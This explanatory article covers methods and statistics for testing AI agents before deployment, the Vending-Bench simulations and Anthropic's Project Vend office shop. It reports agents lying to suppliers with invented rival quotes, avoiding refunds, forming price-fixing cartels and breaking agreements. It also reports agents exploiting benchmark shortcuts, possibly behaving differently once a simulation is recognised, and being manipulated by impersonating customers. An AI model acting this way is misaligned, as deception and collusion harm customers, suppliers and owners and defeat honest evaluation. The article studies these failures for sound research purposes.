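# Testing AI agents before deployment in simulated and real-world environments

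## What a test environment contains and what a result can show

An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, in software or through a machine. A program that answers customers' emails, orders stock and sets prices is an agent, and so is a robot arm that sorts parcels. An agent's mistakes are actions, such as paying the wrong supplier or crushing a parcel, and some of them can't be undone. Developers therefore test an agent before deployment, which means putting it to use for its real purpose. They can test it in a simulator, where a computer calculates the world around the agent, or in a real-world trial, where the agent deals with real objects, people or money.

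An agent that runs a small shop writes emails, finds suppliers, orders drinks and snacks, sets prices, answers complaints and pays the rent. Its developer can test it in a simulated shop, where programs play the suppliers and customers and the money is a number in a file. Another option is a real shop, with a fridge in an office, a few hundred dollars and a colleague who watches the account. Both tests come before deployment, which begins when an owner depends on the shop's income. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, by Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, surveys ten recent tests, including an office shop of this sort run by the testing firm Andon Labs and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

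A run is one complete attempt by the agent. If each run of the shop lasts a month, a developer with enough computing power can simulate three hundred runs in days, while three hundred consecutive runs in the office would take twenty-five years. Kapoor and colleagues concede that each of the open-ended, mostly real-world tests they favour has a sample size of one.

### The parts of a test environment

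A test environment is everything the agent meets during a test. For cars, aircraft and robots, *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes it using disturbances x that act on the system and its surroundings, a rule f that turns them into a history of states s = f(x), and a safety property that sorts histories into acceptable ones and failures. The description needs more parts for software agents, because they can read files, call tools and sometimes reach the procedure that grades them. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides a test into four components: the environment, the flow of information, the scoring function, and a check that the agent earned its score in the intended way.

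The shop can usefully be divided into seven parts. If any part is left out or reduced to a stub, some failures can no longer appear.

| Part | In the shop | A failure that stays hidden without it |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | Cash, stock, open orders and old emails when the run starts | The agent inherits an open order and buys the same goods again |
| Dynamics | How sales respond to price and season, how fast food spoils, how long deliveries take | The agent buys more milk than it can sell before the milk turns |
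| Counterparties | Suppliers, customers, the landlord | The agent gives a discount to anybody who claims to deserve one |
| Tools | Email, bank transfers, web search | A transfer times out after the money has left, and the agent pays twice |
| Disturbances | A late delivery, a power cut, a jump in prices | The agent keeps promising customers stock that never came |
| Time span | A day, a month, a year | The agent forgets in June what it agreed with a supplier in February |
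| Scorer | The procedure that decides whether the run succeeded | The agent ends the month rich because it left its bills unpaid |

A test environment for a robot arm has the same parts, but their relative importance differs. There is no other party to negotiate with, and friction matters a great deal. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder et al., 2025) defines an environment as the robot with its dynamics and starting pose, the objects with their shapes and materials, and the lighting and background.

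Time span adds the most to the number of cases a full test would have to cover. If any one of five things can happen in the shop each day, a thirty-day month has 5³⁰ possible courses, or roughly 9 × 10²⁰. No developer will run them all, so every test covers only a sample, and what the result means depends on how the developer chose that sample.

Scorers need closer checking than they usually get, because they can give very different performances the same score. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) points out that a pass/fail scorer gives a robot policy (the learned rule that turns what a robot senses into what it does) 0% whether it completes nine tenths of a task every time or never moves. In the shop, a scorer based only on the closing bank balance can give the same score to a good month and a month of unpaid invoices.

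### Fidelity and coverage

An environment with all seven parts can still differ from the real shop in two unrelated ways, fidelity and coverage. Fidelity is how closely the environment's responses match those of the real world in the same situation. The deployment distribution is the range of situations the agent will meet in deployment and how often each occurs. Coverage is how much of that distribution the environment can produce.

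If the developer builds the simulated shop from two years of till receipts, its sales on an ordinary day may come within a can or two of the real shop's. But the simulation will contain no dishonest customers, because receipts don't record attempts to get refunds for drinks that were never bought. An agent that refunds everyone who asks would therefore pass every run, and ten thousand more runs would not expose the flaw.

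A test environment can also have the opposite fault of wide coverage but poor fidelity. For example, a developer might write thirty kinds of swindler into a crude simulator but give them all the same three stilted lines. It would then be hard to tell whether an agent that resists these swindlers would resist a plausible one.

Badithela and colleagues attribute the gap between simulated and real results in robotics to differences in lighting, surface textures, contact physics and friction. These are errors in how accurately the simulation reproduces what it includes, such as a cup that slides differently on a simulated table than on a real one. Developers can measure these errors by running the same situation in simulation and in reality, as Badithela and colleagues do. However, paired trials cannot reveal a situation missing from the set they are sampled from, because it will appear in neither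 the real trial nor the simulated one.

A real-world trial has no fidelity problem, but its coverage can be narrow and unrepresentative. One month of trading in an office includes no Christmas rush and perhaps no theft, and the customers may all be colleagues of the developer. A simulator may cover rare events better than a year of real trading does, if its author thought to include them.

Safety engineers also use "coverage" in a narrower sense, to mean how well the tests fill the space of possible disturbances. Corso and colleagues list measures of this. One of them, dispersion, is the radius of the largest ball in that space that contains no test point. Low dispersion means that the tests have left no large hole in the space the simulator offers. It doesn't account for disturbances that nobody built into the simulator, or measure the share of deployment that falls outside it.

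### Finding failures, estimating their rate, comparing two agents

A developer may test agents to find failures, to estimate how often they occur, or to learn which of two agents is better. These three kinds of test are easy to confuse because they all produce a count of passes and failures, but each needs a different sample of situations.

Falsification, as Corso and colleagues call it, is the search for a sequence of disturbances that makes a system break its safety property. A cost function guides the search by measuring how close each run came to failure. For aircraft, this might be the shortest distance between two planes; for the shop, it might be the lowest cash balance of the month. The tester then tries forged invoices, suppliers who want payment in advance and customers who claim to be the owner. A single failure proves that the agent can fail, but the proportion of failed runs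 doesn't show how often it would fail in deployment, because the tester chose the situations to provoke failure. The search also doesn't find every way the agent can fail. Falsification methods tend to converge on one failure, such as the most likely or the most severe, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024).

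An estimate of an agent's failure rate has to reflect how often each situation will occur in deployment. If the test uses those same frequencies, rare failures hardly ever turn up. The standard remedy is importance sampling, in which the tester makes dangerous situations more common than they really are, then weights each run by its real probability divided by its probability in the test. Suppose each run simulates a month, a fraudster appears in one real month out of 500, and the tester puts one into every second run. Out of 200 runs, 100 contain a fraudster, and the agent fails in 40 of these and in none of the others. The raw failure rate is 20%, but each fraud run has a weight of (1/500) ÷ (1/2) = 0.004, so the estimated real rate is 40 × 0.004 ÷ 200, or 0.08%. The tester needs a reliable figure for how often fraudsters really appear, and every kind of situation that leads to failure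 must have some chance of appearing in the test, because weighting cannot correct for situations that are left out.

The best way to compare two agents is to test both on the same items. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that when two systems tend to fail on the same items, using identical items for both reduces the variance of the difference between their scores, so the tester gains precision without running more tests. Suppose agents A and B each run the same 100 simulated months. Both succeed in 60 and both fail in 20, while A alone succeeds in 15 and B alone in 5, so A leads by 75% to 65%. If the tester treats the two sets of results as unrelated, the 95% confidence interval for A's lead runs from roughly −3 to 23 percentage points, and B might be the better agent. If the tester compares the results month by month, the interval runs from roughly 1 to 19 points, which excludes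 zero and supports A's lead. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also recommends paired comparison as a general practice.

The 80 months with identical outcomes did not help rank the agents. A tester who cares only about the ranking can therefore replace these easy months with harder ones, but the ranking then holds for that mix of situations and could reverse in another.

Robot laboratories seldom run enough trials to detect small differences in success rate. Telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one, at the usual 5% significance and 80% power, takes about 356 independent trials of each policy, according to the survey *Physical AI* (2026). Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) report in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* that the usual number is 10 to 60. They also warn that if a tester sees an unclear result, adds, say, ten trials and repeats the same test,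 the stated error rate no longer holds, because the second test is another opportunity for a difference to appear by chance. Their procedure sets the stopping rules in advance, so the tester can check the results after every trial. It needed up to 32% fewer trials than the best earlier methods of that kind.

### When every run passes

Developers hope for a test record without failures, but such a record is easy to overrate. The same problem arose earlier in small medical trials where no patient was harmed. In *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*, Carter and Woolson (2004) give a short derivation of the exact upper bound on the true rate of harm in such trials, and it applies unchanged to agent failures.

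Let p be the probability that the agent fails in a run. It passes one run with probability 1 − p, and n independent runs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the more surprising an unbroken series of passes would be. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the series would have had a probability of only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For large n this is roughly 3/n, because ln 0.05 is close to −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember this approximation, for n above 30, whenever someone reports a complication rate of zero.

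With n = 25 the bound is 11.3%. An agent that ruins the shop in one month out of nine would still have about one chance in twenty of completing 25 simulated months without ruining it. With n = 300 the bound is about 1%, and to reach 0.1% the developer needs about 3,000 clean runs. A lower confidence level requires fewer runs. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to learned control policies and calculates that a 5% bound at 90% confidence takes about 45 clean episodes. At 95% confidence, the same bound would take 59.

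Whether 1% is good enough depends on the scale of deployment. If the owner opens a hundred such shops and they fail independently at that rate, the chance that at least one fails in a given month is 63%. It also matters whether an agent keeps its progress after a failed attempt. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous four-step task in which an agent has failed all ten attempts at each step. If a developer wants 97.5% confidence that the chance of the agent completing the whole task stays under 1%, those forty failures support that claim for up to 169 further attempts when every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only 10 when it keeps its progress.

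The bound depends on two assumptions that real tests may not meet. The first is that the runs are independent. Three hundred runs may consist of ten scripted months repeated thirty times each. If the script determines the outcome, the developer has only ten independent observations, and the bound is 26% instead of 1%. Miller measured a milder version of this effect on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for questions that share a passage tripled the standard error. *Physical AI* notes that robot trials can also be correlated when they share a set-up or operator.

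Published results of zero often lack the detail a reader needs to check this assumption. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results in developers' own documents. OpenAI's figure came from repeated runs of one task, and Anthropic's denominator counted tasks, each attempted thirty times, so neither number can be used as n in the formula. In robotics, *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) reports that papers commonly give a success rate with little or no information on the number of runs, the starting conditions or what counted as success.

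The other assumption is that the runs come from the situations of interest. In the simulator without dishonest customers, 300 months without a failure put an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate among honest customers, but do not bound the rate among all customers. A run's starting point can also violate the assumption. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues have to assume that the agent's chance of success from a prepared state is at least as high as from any state it reaches in deployment, and they state that the test does not check this. Similarly, a run of the shop that starts with orderly books may reveal little about how the agent performs after months of its own bookkeeping errors.

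If some runs fail, the developer can fix the causes and then estimate how likely a new kind of failure is. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a way to estimate this, which divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. If 200 months in the shop produce nine kinds of failure, and four of those occur only once, the chance that the next month brings a tenth kind is about 4/200, or 2%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into an upper bound that stays valid however often the developer checks it, so testing can stop once the bound falls below a chosen threshold. The basic method again requires independent draws from the deployment distribution, but the paper extends it to cases where the test distribution differs from the deployment distribution in a known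 way.

### Four readings of a result

All of these calculations assume that each recorded pass and failure is correct. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises readers who see a report of zero adverse effects to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for harm, how many patients they followed, and for how long. A developer has to ask similar questions about the scorer and the time span of the test, for failures as well as passes. Every result has four possible interpretations.

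A test result may be a true failure, as when a forged invoice arrives and the agent pays it. The agent may also fail because of a defect in the environment, as when the simulated bank rejects a valid account number and the rent goes unpaid. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of web agents that stop at a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep programs out, although the agents could have done the task behind it. A result may also be a true pass, as when the agent compares the forged invoice with its orders and refuses to pay. Or the agent may pass only because no forged invoice arrived, so the environment never posed the problem.

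An agent can also pass a task without solving the problem it was meant to test. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, require that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. A task breaks this rule if an agent without the ability can pass it through a shortcut, or if the task is impossible even for an agent with the ability. They checked ten popular agent tests and found seven with faults in the tasks and seven with faults in the grading. In τ-bench, a test of customer service, a program that returned empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, because on some of them the right outcome was to change nothing. In KernelBench, a test of writing code for graphics processors, the correct answers were still in the processor's memory, where an agent's program could fetch them.

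Shao and colleagues measure how much such shortcuts add to a score by comparing an agent's scores on the same task with the shortcut open and closed. In the pairs they could construct, the difference was between 0.45 and 1.00, presumably on a scale where 1 is full marks. They also examined 2,385 records from 15 agent tests and reported that shortcuts were exposed and exploited in 67.0% of the records from one test, Frontier Science. A language model made these attributions, which the researchers then checked against the logs, and the 15 tests are not a random sample, so the percentages are a poor guide to agent tests in general. The researchers check first whether the shortcut was open, then whether the agent took it, and finally whether the scorer gave credit for the result. This order is useful for any test, because a pass is still valid if the agent never tried an open shortcut.

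A developer cannot determine which of the four readings applies from the score alone, but can often do so from the log of the run. Logs of passes need reading as much as those of failures. Two controls also help and take little effort. The first is to run an agent that does nothing. If it passes, the task did not require the ability being tested. The second, which Zhu and colleagues recommend, is to run a scripted solution known to be correct. If it fails, the environment is at fault. In the shop test, the first control would be a shopkeeper who never places an order, and the second would be one who follows a sound plan written by hand. Neither control would reveal that the simulation lacks a swindler or that the agent behaved well only because it recognised a simulation.

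## A simulated vending business: Vending-Bench

Vending-Bench simulates a vending machine business. Andon Labs released it in February 2025 to test whether a language model can keep a simple business going for months. The agent orders drinks and snacks, fills the machine, sets prices and collects the money. Each step is easy, but the agent has to keep track of what it has ordered and paid for the whole time. Andon Labs has since built a second version, whose leaderboard lists 63 models, and a competitive version called Vending-Bench Arena.

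### How a run works

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes the first version in full. In it, the agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the machine's location. The machine has twelve slots, half of them for small items and half for large ones. The agent acts by calling tools that send an email, search the web or show the bank balance. Each call advances the simulated clock by five minutes to five hours. Another tool skips to the next morning, when the agent receives a list of the previous day's sales and any new emails.

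To buy stock, the agent searches the web for wholesalers and emails them. If the address belongs to a real company, the simulator looks up what that company sells, and OpenAI's GPT-4o writes a plausible reply. An order must include the products, the quantities, the delivery address and an account to charge. The goods reach a storeroom a few days later, and the agent gets an email when they arrive. The agent can't fill the machine itself, so it sends written instructions to a sub-agent, a second program that stands in for a human helper and can stock the machine, collect the cash and change the prices.

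The simulator uses a formula to calculate how much customers buy. For each product, GPT-4o chooses a reference price, a number of daily sales at that price, and a price elasticity, which is the percentage by which sales change when the price rises by 1%. Suppose a can costs the agent $1.50, the reference price is $2, customers buy six cans a day at that price, and the elasticity is −1.5. If the agent charges $2.50, 25% more, sales fall by about 37.5% to 3.75 cans. The agent then earns $3.75 a day on that product instead of $3.00, but it can only learn this by trying the higher price. The simulator also adjusts sales for the weekday, the month, the weather and the range of products on offer, adds some random noise, and never sells more than the machine holds.

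A run uses about 25 million tokens (fragments of words), but at each step the model receives only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history. To make up for this, the agent can keep notes in a scratchpad, a table of labelled entries, and a database searchable by similarity of meaning. The run ends after 2,000 messages, or sooner if the agent fails to pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth, which consists of its cash, the money still in the machine, and the unsold stock at wholesale prices.

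### Runs that never recovered

Backlund and Petersson compared nine models with one person, who worked for five hours with no prior knowledge of the task and ended with $844.05. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with a mean of $2,217.93, but it sold nothing in its worst run. Every model had runs that broke down, and most breakdowns began the same way. The agent placed an order, received an email with a delivery date, and on the morning of that date assumed the goods had arrived. It told the sub-agent to stock the machine, but the goods weren't due until later that day, so the sub-agent reported an error. Instead of waiting a few hours or checking the storeroom again, either of which would have been enough, the agent tried to solve a problem that didn't exist.

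In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent decided the business had failed and announced its closure. When it noticed that the $2 fee was still leaving its account, it reported a cybercrime to the FBI. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, accused a supplier of keeping its money for goods that had in fact arrived, and wrote every day with a shorter legal deadline, from thirty days down to one second. OpenAI's o3-mini began typing its commands as ordinary text and made no working tool call for about 1,300 messages. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered in one run, after several hundred wasted messages, when it reread the delivery email and saw that it had tried to fill the machine before the email arrived. The agents had access to the information they needed, so these failures were their own and not defects in the environment.

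Lack of memory probably wasn't why the models stopped selling. Backlund and Petersson found a correlation of only 0.167 between the day each model's 30,000-token context window filled up and the day its sales stopped. That figure is based on only nine data points, so it is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.56 to 0.75. More useful evidence is that Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its window was full, and that GPT-4o mini did worse with a 60,000-token window than with a smaller one.

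The scoring also had weaknesses. The clock moves only when the agent acts, so an agent that gives up in the second week stops paying the daily fee and keeps the rest of its cash. Sonnet's lowest net worth, $476, is exactly the starting money less twelve daily fees, and four of the nine models had a mean below that. Counting stock as wealth also raised the scores of poorly managed runs. In its highest-scoring run, Sonnet kept ordering goods while its storeroom filled up. Only one of the ten runs by Sonnet and o3-mini ended with more than $500 in cash.

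### What the second version exposed

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* runs for a simulated year and scores only the final bank balance, and the agent is told this at the start. An agent that does nothing now goes bankrupt before the year ends, because its $500 covers only 250 days of fees. A run now takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Andon Labs also improved the tools for notes and reminders, and added several kinds of problems it had encountered while running real vending machines.

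Some suppliers now quote absurd prices, or advertise one thing and sell another. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026, sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as the earlier Opus 4.7. In one run it paid more than $9,000 for a "membership". Honest suppliers now bargain as well, and Opus 4.8 accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated. Anthropic found a related weakness in its own tests. Opus 4.8 was somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 against prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in text that the agent reads.

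Suppliers can also go out of business. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports, from Andon Labs' documentation, that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 paid a supplier before receiving an order specification, and the supplier turned out to have closed. An agent that keeps no reserve does worse when deliveries are late. Opus 4.8 often left its machine mostly empty while Opus 4.7 kept its machine stocked, although bad planning can empty a machine even when deliveries are on time. Customers can now write in and demand refunds, which gives the agent a reason to cheat them that it didn't have in the first version.

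The longer run made it harder for the agents to keep good records. At its highest reasoning setting, Opus 4.8 rewrote the same strategy document about a hundred times per run and accumulated overlapping notes. It did much better at a lower setting. Andon Labs suspects that the extra reasoning filled the context window (the text the model can see at once) faster, forcing the agent to condense its history more often and lose details each time. The logs contained more than twice as many condensations at the highest setting, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

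*Vending-Bench* judges an agent mainly by its final economic result, so somebody had to read the logs to discover the fraudulent memberships and the empty machine. The simulated supermarkets and online stores that followed have the same limit because, according to *AutoVend* (2026), they also judge an agent mainly by that result.

### What five runs can show

The leaderboard lists each model's mean balance over five runs. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranked first with $15,515 ± $1,074, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182 ± $2,094 and Opus 4.7 with $10,937 ± $1,181. Five runs is a small sample for results that vary this much.

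Let m be the mean of the five balances and s their sample standard deviation, which measures how far single runs typically lie from the mean. The uncertainty of the mean itself is s/√5. For a 95% interval the tester multiplies this by a factor from Student's t-distribution. With five runs the factor is 2.776. It exceeds the familiar 1.96 because the tester has to estimate the spread from the same five runs. The interval is therefore

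m ± 2.776 × s/√5 = m ± 1.24 s.

If the leaderboard's ± figures are sample standard deviations, Opus 5's true mean lies between about $8,600 and $13,800. Its $245 lead over Opus 4.7 is then not statistically significant, because the interval for the difference runs from roughly −$2,400 to $2,800. Astra's lead over Opus 5 is significant, with an interval from about $1,750 to $6,900. But Andon Labs doesn't define the ± figures, and they may be standard errors, meaning standard deviations already divided by √5. If so, the interval for Astra's lead runs from about −$1,400 to $10,100, and even first place is uncertain.

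The formula also assumes that balances roughly follow a bell curve. Gemini 1.5 Flash's balances in the first version didn't, because one run went well and the other four collapsed within days. Readers need to see all five balances in a case like this, since neither the mean nor the interval describes a typical run.

More runs would narrow the interval, but each one adds fees. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) puts the fees for one simulated year at $104 with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with Astra. The models in that September post ran six times each, which lowers the multiplier from 1.24 with five runs to 1.05. Halving the five-run interval takes thirteen runs, or about $10,500 in fees for Astra.

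### Several agents at one location

In Vending-Bench Arena, each agent runs its own vending machine at the same location. The agents can email one another, trade goods and send money, but Andon Labs scores each separately. Competition changes what the test measures because another agent can undercut a price the morning after it appears, whereas simulated customers follow a fixed formula. Opus 4.8 priced its Coke well above the competition and refused to lower the price when sales stopped, although Arena customers almost always choose the cheapest option.

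In the July 2026 round, Opus 5 competed with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The agents knew that their rivals were AI systems but not which models they were, because they all went by human pseudonyms. They could complain to a "management" that never stepped in. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that everyone charge at least $2.15 for drinks bought at $1.50. After the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. According to Inc. Russia, Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and Opus 5 lowered its price to $2.14 the next day. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had broken the agreement first, then demanded that management punish Opus 5 for breaking it.

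GPT-5.6 Sol finished this round with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to the Japanese news site TechFeed. Some press reports merged this round with the single-agent test, in which Opus 5 earned its record mean of $11,182 without any rivals. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) attributes that figure to a year of "competitive vending machine operation", and a headline that TechFeed cites said Opus 5 colluded with its rivals to win, although it came second against them. The merged accounts suggest that collusion produced the record, which could mislead readers about whether cartels are profitable.

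A score in the Arena also depends on who else is playing. When each model played alone, GPT-5.6 Sol made less than Opus 5 ($9,619 against $11,182), but it finished slightly ahead of Opus 5 in the Arena in July. In September, GPT-6 Sol won three of four games against Claude Opus 5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.7. Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 ended within $200 of each other, and these games don't show how either would have done against Kimi K3.

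### Misconduct nobody asked for

Andon Labs never told an agent to lie or fix prices, but the logs contain many examples of both. Opus 4.6 was the first of these models to draw wide attention for this behaviour, and the details about it below come from Futurism and from Claude World, a website that summarised Andon Labs' findings. The details for Opus 4.8 come from a post by Andon Labs, and those for Claude Fable 5 come from the company's *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The refund figures for Opus 5 come from TechRepublic.

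| Model | Towards suppliers | Refunds | Price agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Posed as a loyal customer who bought from nobody else, and got 40% off; invented rival quotes for chips | Listed "refund avoidance" among its successes, with savings of hundreds of dollars | Recruited all three rivals into a cartel; bottled water rose to $3 |
| Opus 4.8 | Andon Labs found no deception | Andon Labs found no false promises of refunds | Still fixed prices, but less often than earlier models; cartels in 4 of 12 runs of other business simulations |
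| Fable 5 | Claimed that another distributor had quoted less | Considered skipping a payment because the customers were simulated | The only model to start cartels in five Arena runs; cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations |
| Opus 5 | Invented rival quotes | Paid $8.54 over six Arena runs, against $655 by GPT-5.6 Sol | Proposed or joined cartels in all six Arena runs; broke 11 agreements |

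In Andon Labs' internal simulations, which are separate from Vending-Bench, Fable 5 formed 9 cartels in 12 runs and Opus 4.8 formed 4 in 12. These counts are imprecise measures of how often each model colludes. If both models had the same underlying tendency to form cartels, a gap at least this wide would still appear about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to collude, but Andon Labs found that the share of its emails about coordination was also more than double Opus 4.8's.

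Opus 5's six out of six is firmer. The bound for an unbroken series of passes applies here too, and if the six games are independent, it rules out a true rate below about 61% at 95% confidence. The counts of broken agreements (eleven by Opus 5, two by GPT-5.6 Sol, one by Kimi K3) are harder to interpret. An agent can only break agreements it has made, so calculating rates would require the number of agreements each model entered.

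Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window or if its written reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. This rule is strict and will miss some lies. Under it, Opus 5.5 lied when it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the resulting prices. In another run, it told a new supplier that it was already paying discounted prices that its supplier had just refused to offer, and the new supplier matched them.

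The newest models show no consistent trend toward better or worse behavior. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, but it lied to suppliers and refused refunds. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to a supplier. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its own notes.

### Does the prompt explain the misconduct?

The agent has little reason to behave well. Under its instructions, it should do "whatever it takes" to maximise its balance, and nothing else will count. No customer can sue, and a complaint to the Arena's management brings only an automatic reply that it may or may not be acted on. An agent that withholds a refund therefore keeps the money without penalty. If it recognises the simulation, it may be playing a game as its author set it up, in which case its conduct doesn't show that it would cheat real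 people. Opus 4.8 reasoned that messages about prices were "allowed in this sim" before it agreed to raise prices.

The simulated suppliers distort the result further. A false quote works if the program playing the supplier accepts it, as happened with Opus 5.5, whereas a real wholesaler might ask to see the invoice. The profit from lying in Vending-Bench therefore depends partly on how readily its suppliers accept false claims. Andon Labs would have to compare them with real suppliers to find out whether the incentive to lie is realistic.

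But the prompt can't explain why the models behaved differently, since they all had the same goal and the same lack of enforcement. Part of the difference comes from the models themselves. GPT-6 Astra has the highest score on the leaderboard and, according to Andon Labs, never lied. GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 in refunds and still beat Opus 5, which paid almost nothing. Ignorance of the rules doesn't explain all of the misconduct either. Opus 5 turned down one price agreement because it might violate the Sherman Act, the American law against cartels, but later proposed that the rivals divide the products among themselves. Lukas Petersson, Andon Labs' co-founder, also objects to the comparison with games. He argues that people can usually tell a game from real life, and that nobody has yet shown that these models can do so reliably.

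A few days before the July results, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. The two findings are compatible because Anthropic used its standard audits, while Andon Labs combined a profit goal with rivals and weak oversight. TechFeed points out that Andon Labs has a commercial interest in finding what standard audits miss. According to Inc. Russia, the researchers see Vending-Bench more as a source of individual observations than as a sound basis for ranking models by trustworthiness.

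I think Opus 5's disposition to join cartels is real but conditional, and the counts can't be applied to a shop with different rules. Opus 5 joins cartels readily when it has a profit goal and faces no enforcement. The test included no owner who had forbidden cartels, so it doesn't show how often Opus 5 would join one against the owner's instructions.

Andon Labs could test whether instructions or penalties stop the lying and price-fixing. It could rerun the same models with one sentence added to the prompt that forbids both, and separately with a management that investigates complaints and imposes fines. If the added sentence is enough, an owner can prevent most of this behavior with clear instructions. If only the fines work, the agent is responding to the risk of punishment, and the owner will have to keep checking its emails. Opus 4.8 seemed to respond to that risk when it declined a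 cartel as "risky and probably against the rules".

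## AI-run shops with real customers

The customers in Vending-Bench are simulated by a formula, so an agent that cheats them harms nobody. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs tried an agent on real customers in an experiment called Project Vend, set in a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Andon Labs later opened a store in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, both of which serve the public.

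### What the agent controlled

Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, describes the first phase. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. For about a month, a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on Slack, the office chat service. It could search the real web and keep notes. It was instructed to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

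Employees of Andon Labs did the physical work, such as restocking the fridge. The agent's email tool couldn't send real emails, so when the agent wrote to a wholesaler, Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler without the agent knowing. Phase one therefore had real customers and goods but simulated suppliers, and it revealed little about how the agent would bargain with real suppliers.

In phase two, Anthropic still gave the agent no payment interface, so it had to check with a person before each purchase. Andon Labs applied a similar rule to the seven office vending machines covered in its *Safety Report* (2025). The agents could see only users' names on Slack, and some customers exploited this by copying the profile of an Andon Labs employee. They persuaded an agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each, but no order went through because a person had to make the final purchase. A tester who counts only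 financial losses would miss that the agent agreed to the sale. If the owner might later remove the human check, the tester has to count what the agent tried to do.

### Phase one: a shop that lost money

The agent lost money largely because it was too obliging. One employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others followed, and the agent quoted prices for metal cubes without looking up what they cost. Its steepest loss came from selling a large batch for less than it had paid. Customers talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods. It also offered 25% off to Anthropic employees. When one of them pointed out that employees were 99% of its customers, the agent agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

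The agent also passed up easy profits. A customer offered $100 for six cans of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which cost $15 online, but the agent said only that it would keep the request in mind. For a time, it told customers to send payments to a made-up account on the payment app Venmo. It did refuse orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances.

On 31 March 2025, the agent described a conversation about restocking with "Sarah" from Andon Labs. When a real employee pointed out that she didn't exist, the agent threatened to find another restocking service, and overnight it claimed to have signed a contract in person at the Simpsons' home address. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their goods itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, and it tried to send many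 emails to Anthropic's security team. It then noticed that it was April Fool's Day, recorded a meeting with security that never took place, and claimed that somebody had modified it to believe it was human as a joke, before going back to work.

Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode or how the agent recovered, but it notes that the set-up was somewhat deceptive. For example, the agent had been told it was using email when it was really using Slack. A defect in the test environment may have contributed to the episode.

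### Phase two: new tools, a manager and three cities

Anthropic published its report on phase two, *Project Vend* (2025), that December. By then it had replaced the model, first with Claude Sonnet 4 and later with Sonnet 4.5. The agent now had software for tracking customers and orders, a web browser, reminders, and a stock list that showed what it had paid for each item. It could also create payment links and collect the money before ordering. Anthropic's prompts made it research the price and delivery time of a new product before answering a request. A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive, and a third, Clothius, designed and sold merchandise. The business expanded to New York and London and added a second machine in San Francisco.

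Anthropic's shop went from heavy losses in April and May 2025 to steady profits from October, according to a chart of weekly results described in The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. Anthropic counts the forced procedures among the most effective changes. This is plausible because they directly targeted the hasty quotes of phase one, but the changes overlapped, so the chart doesn't show how much each one helped.

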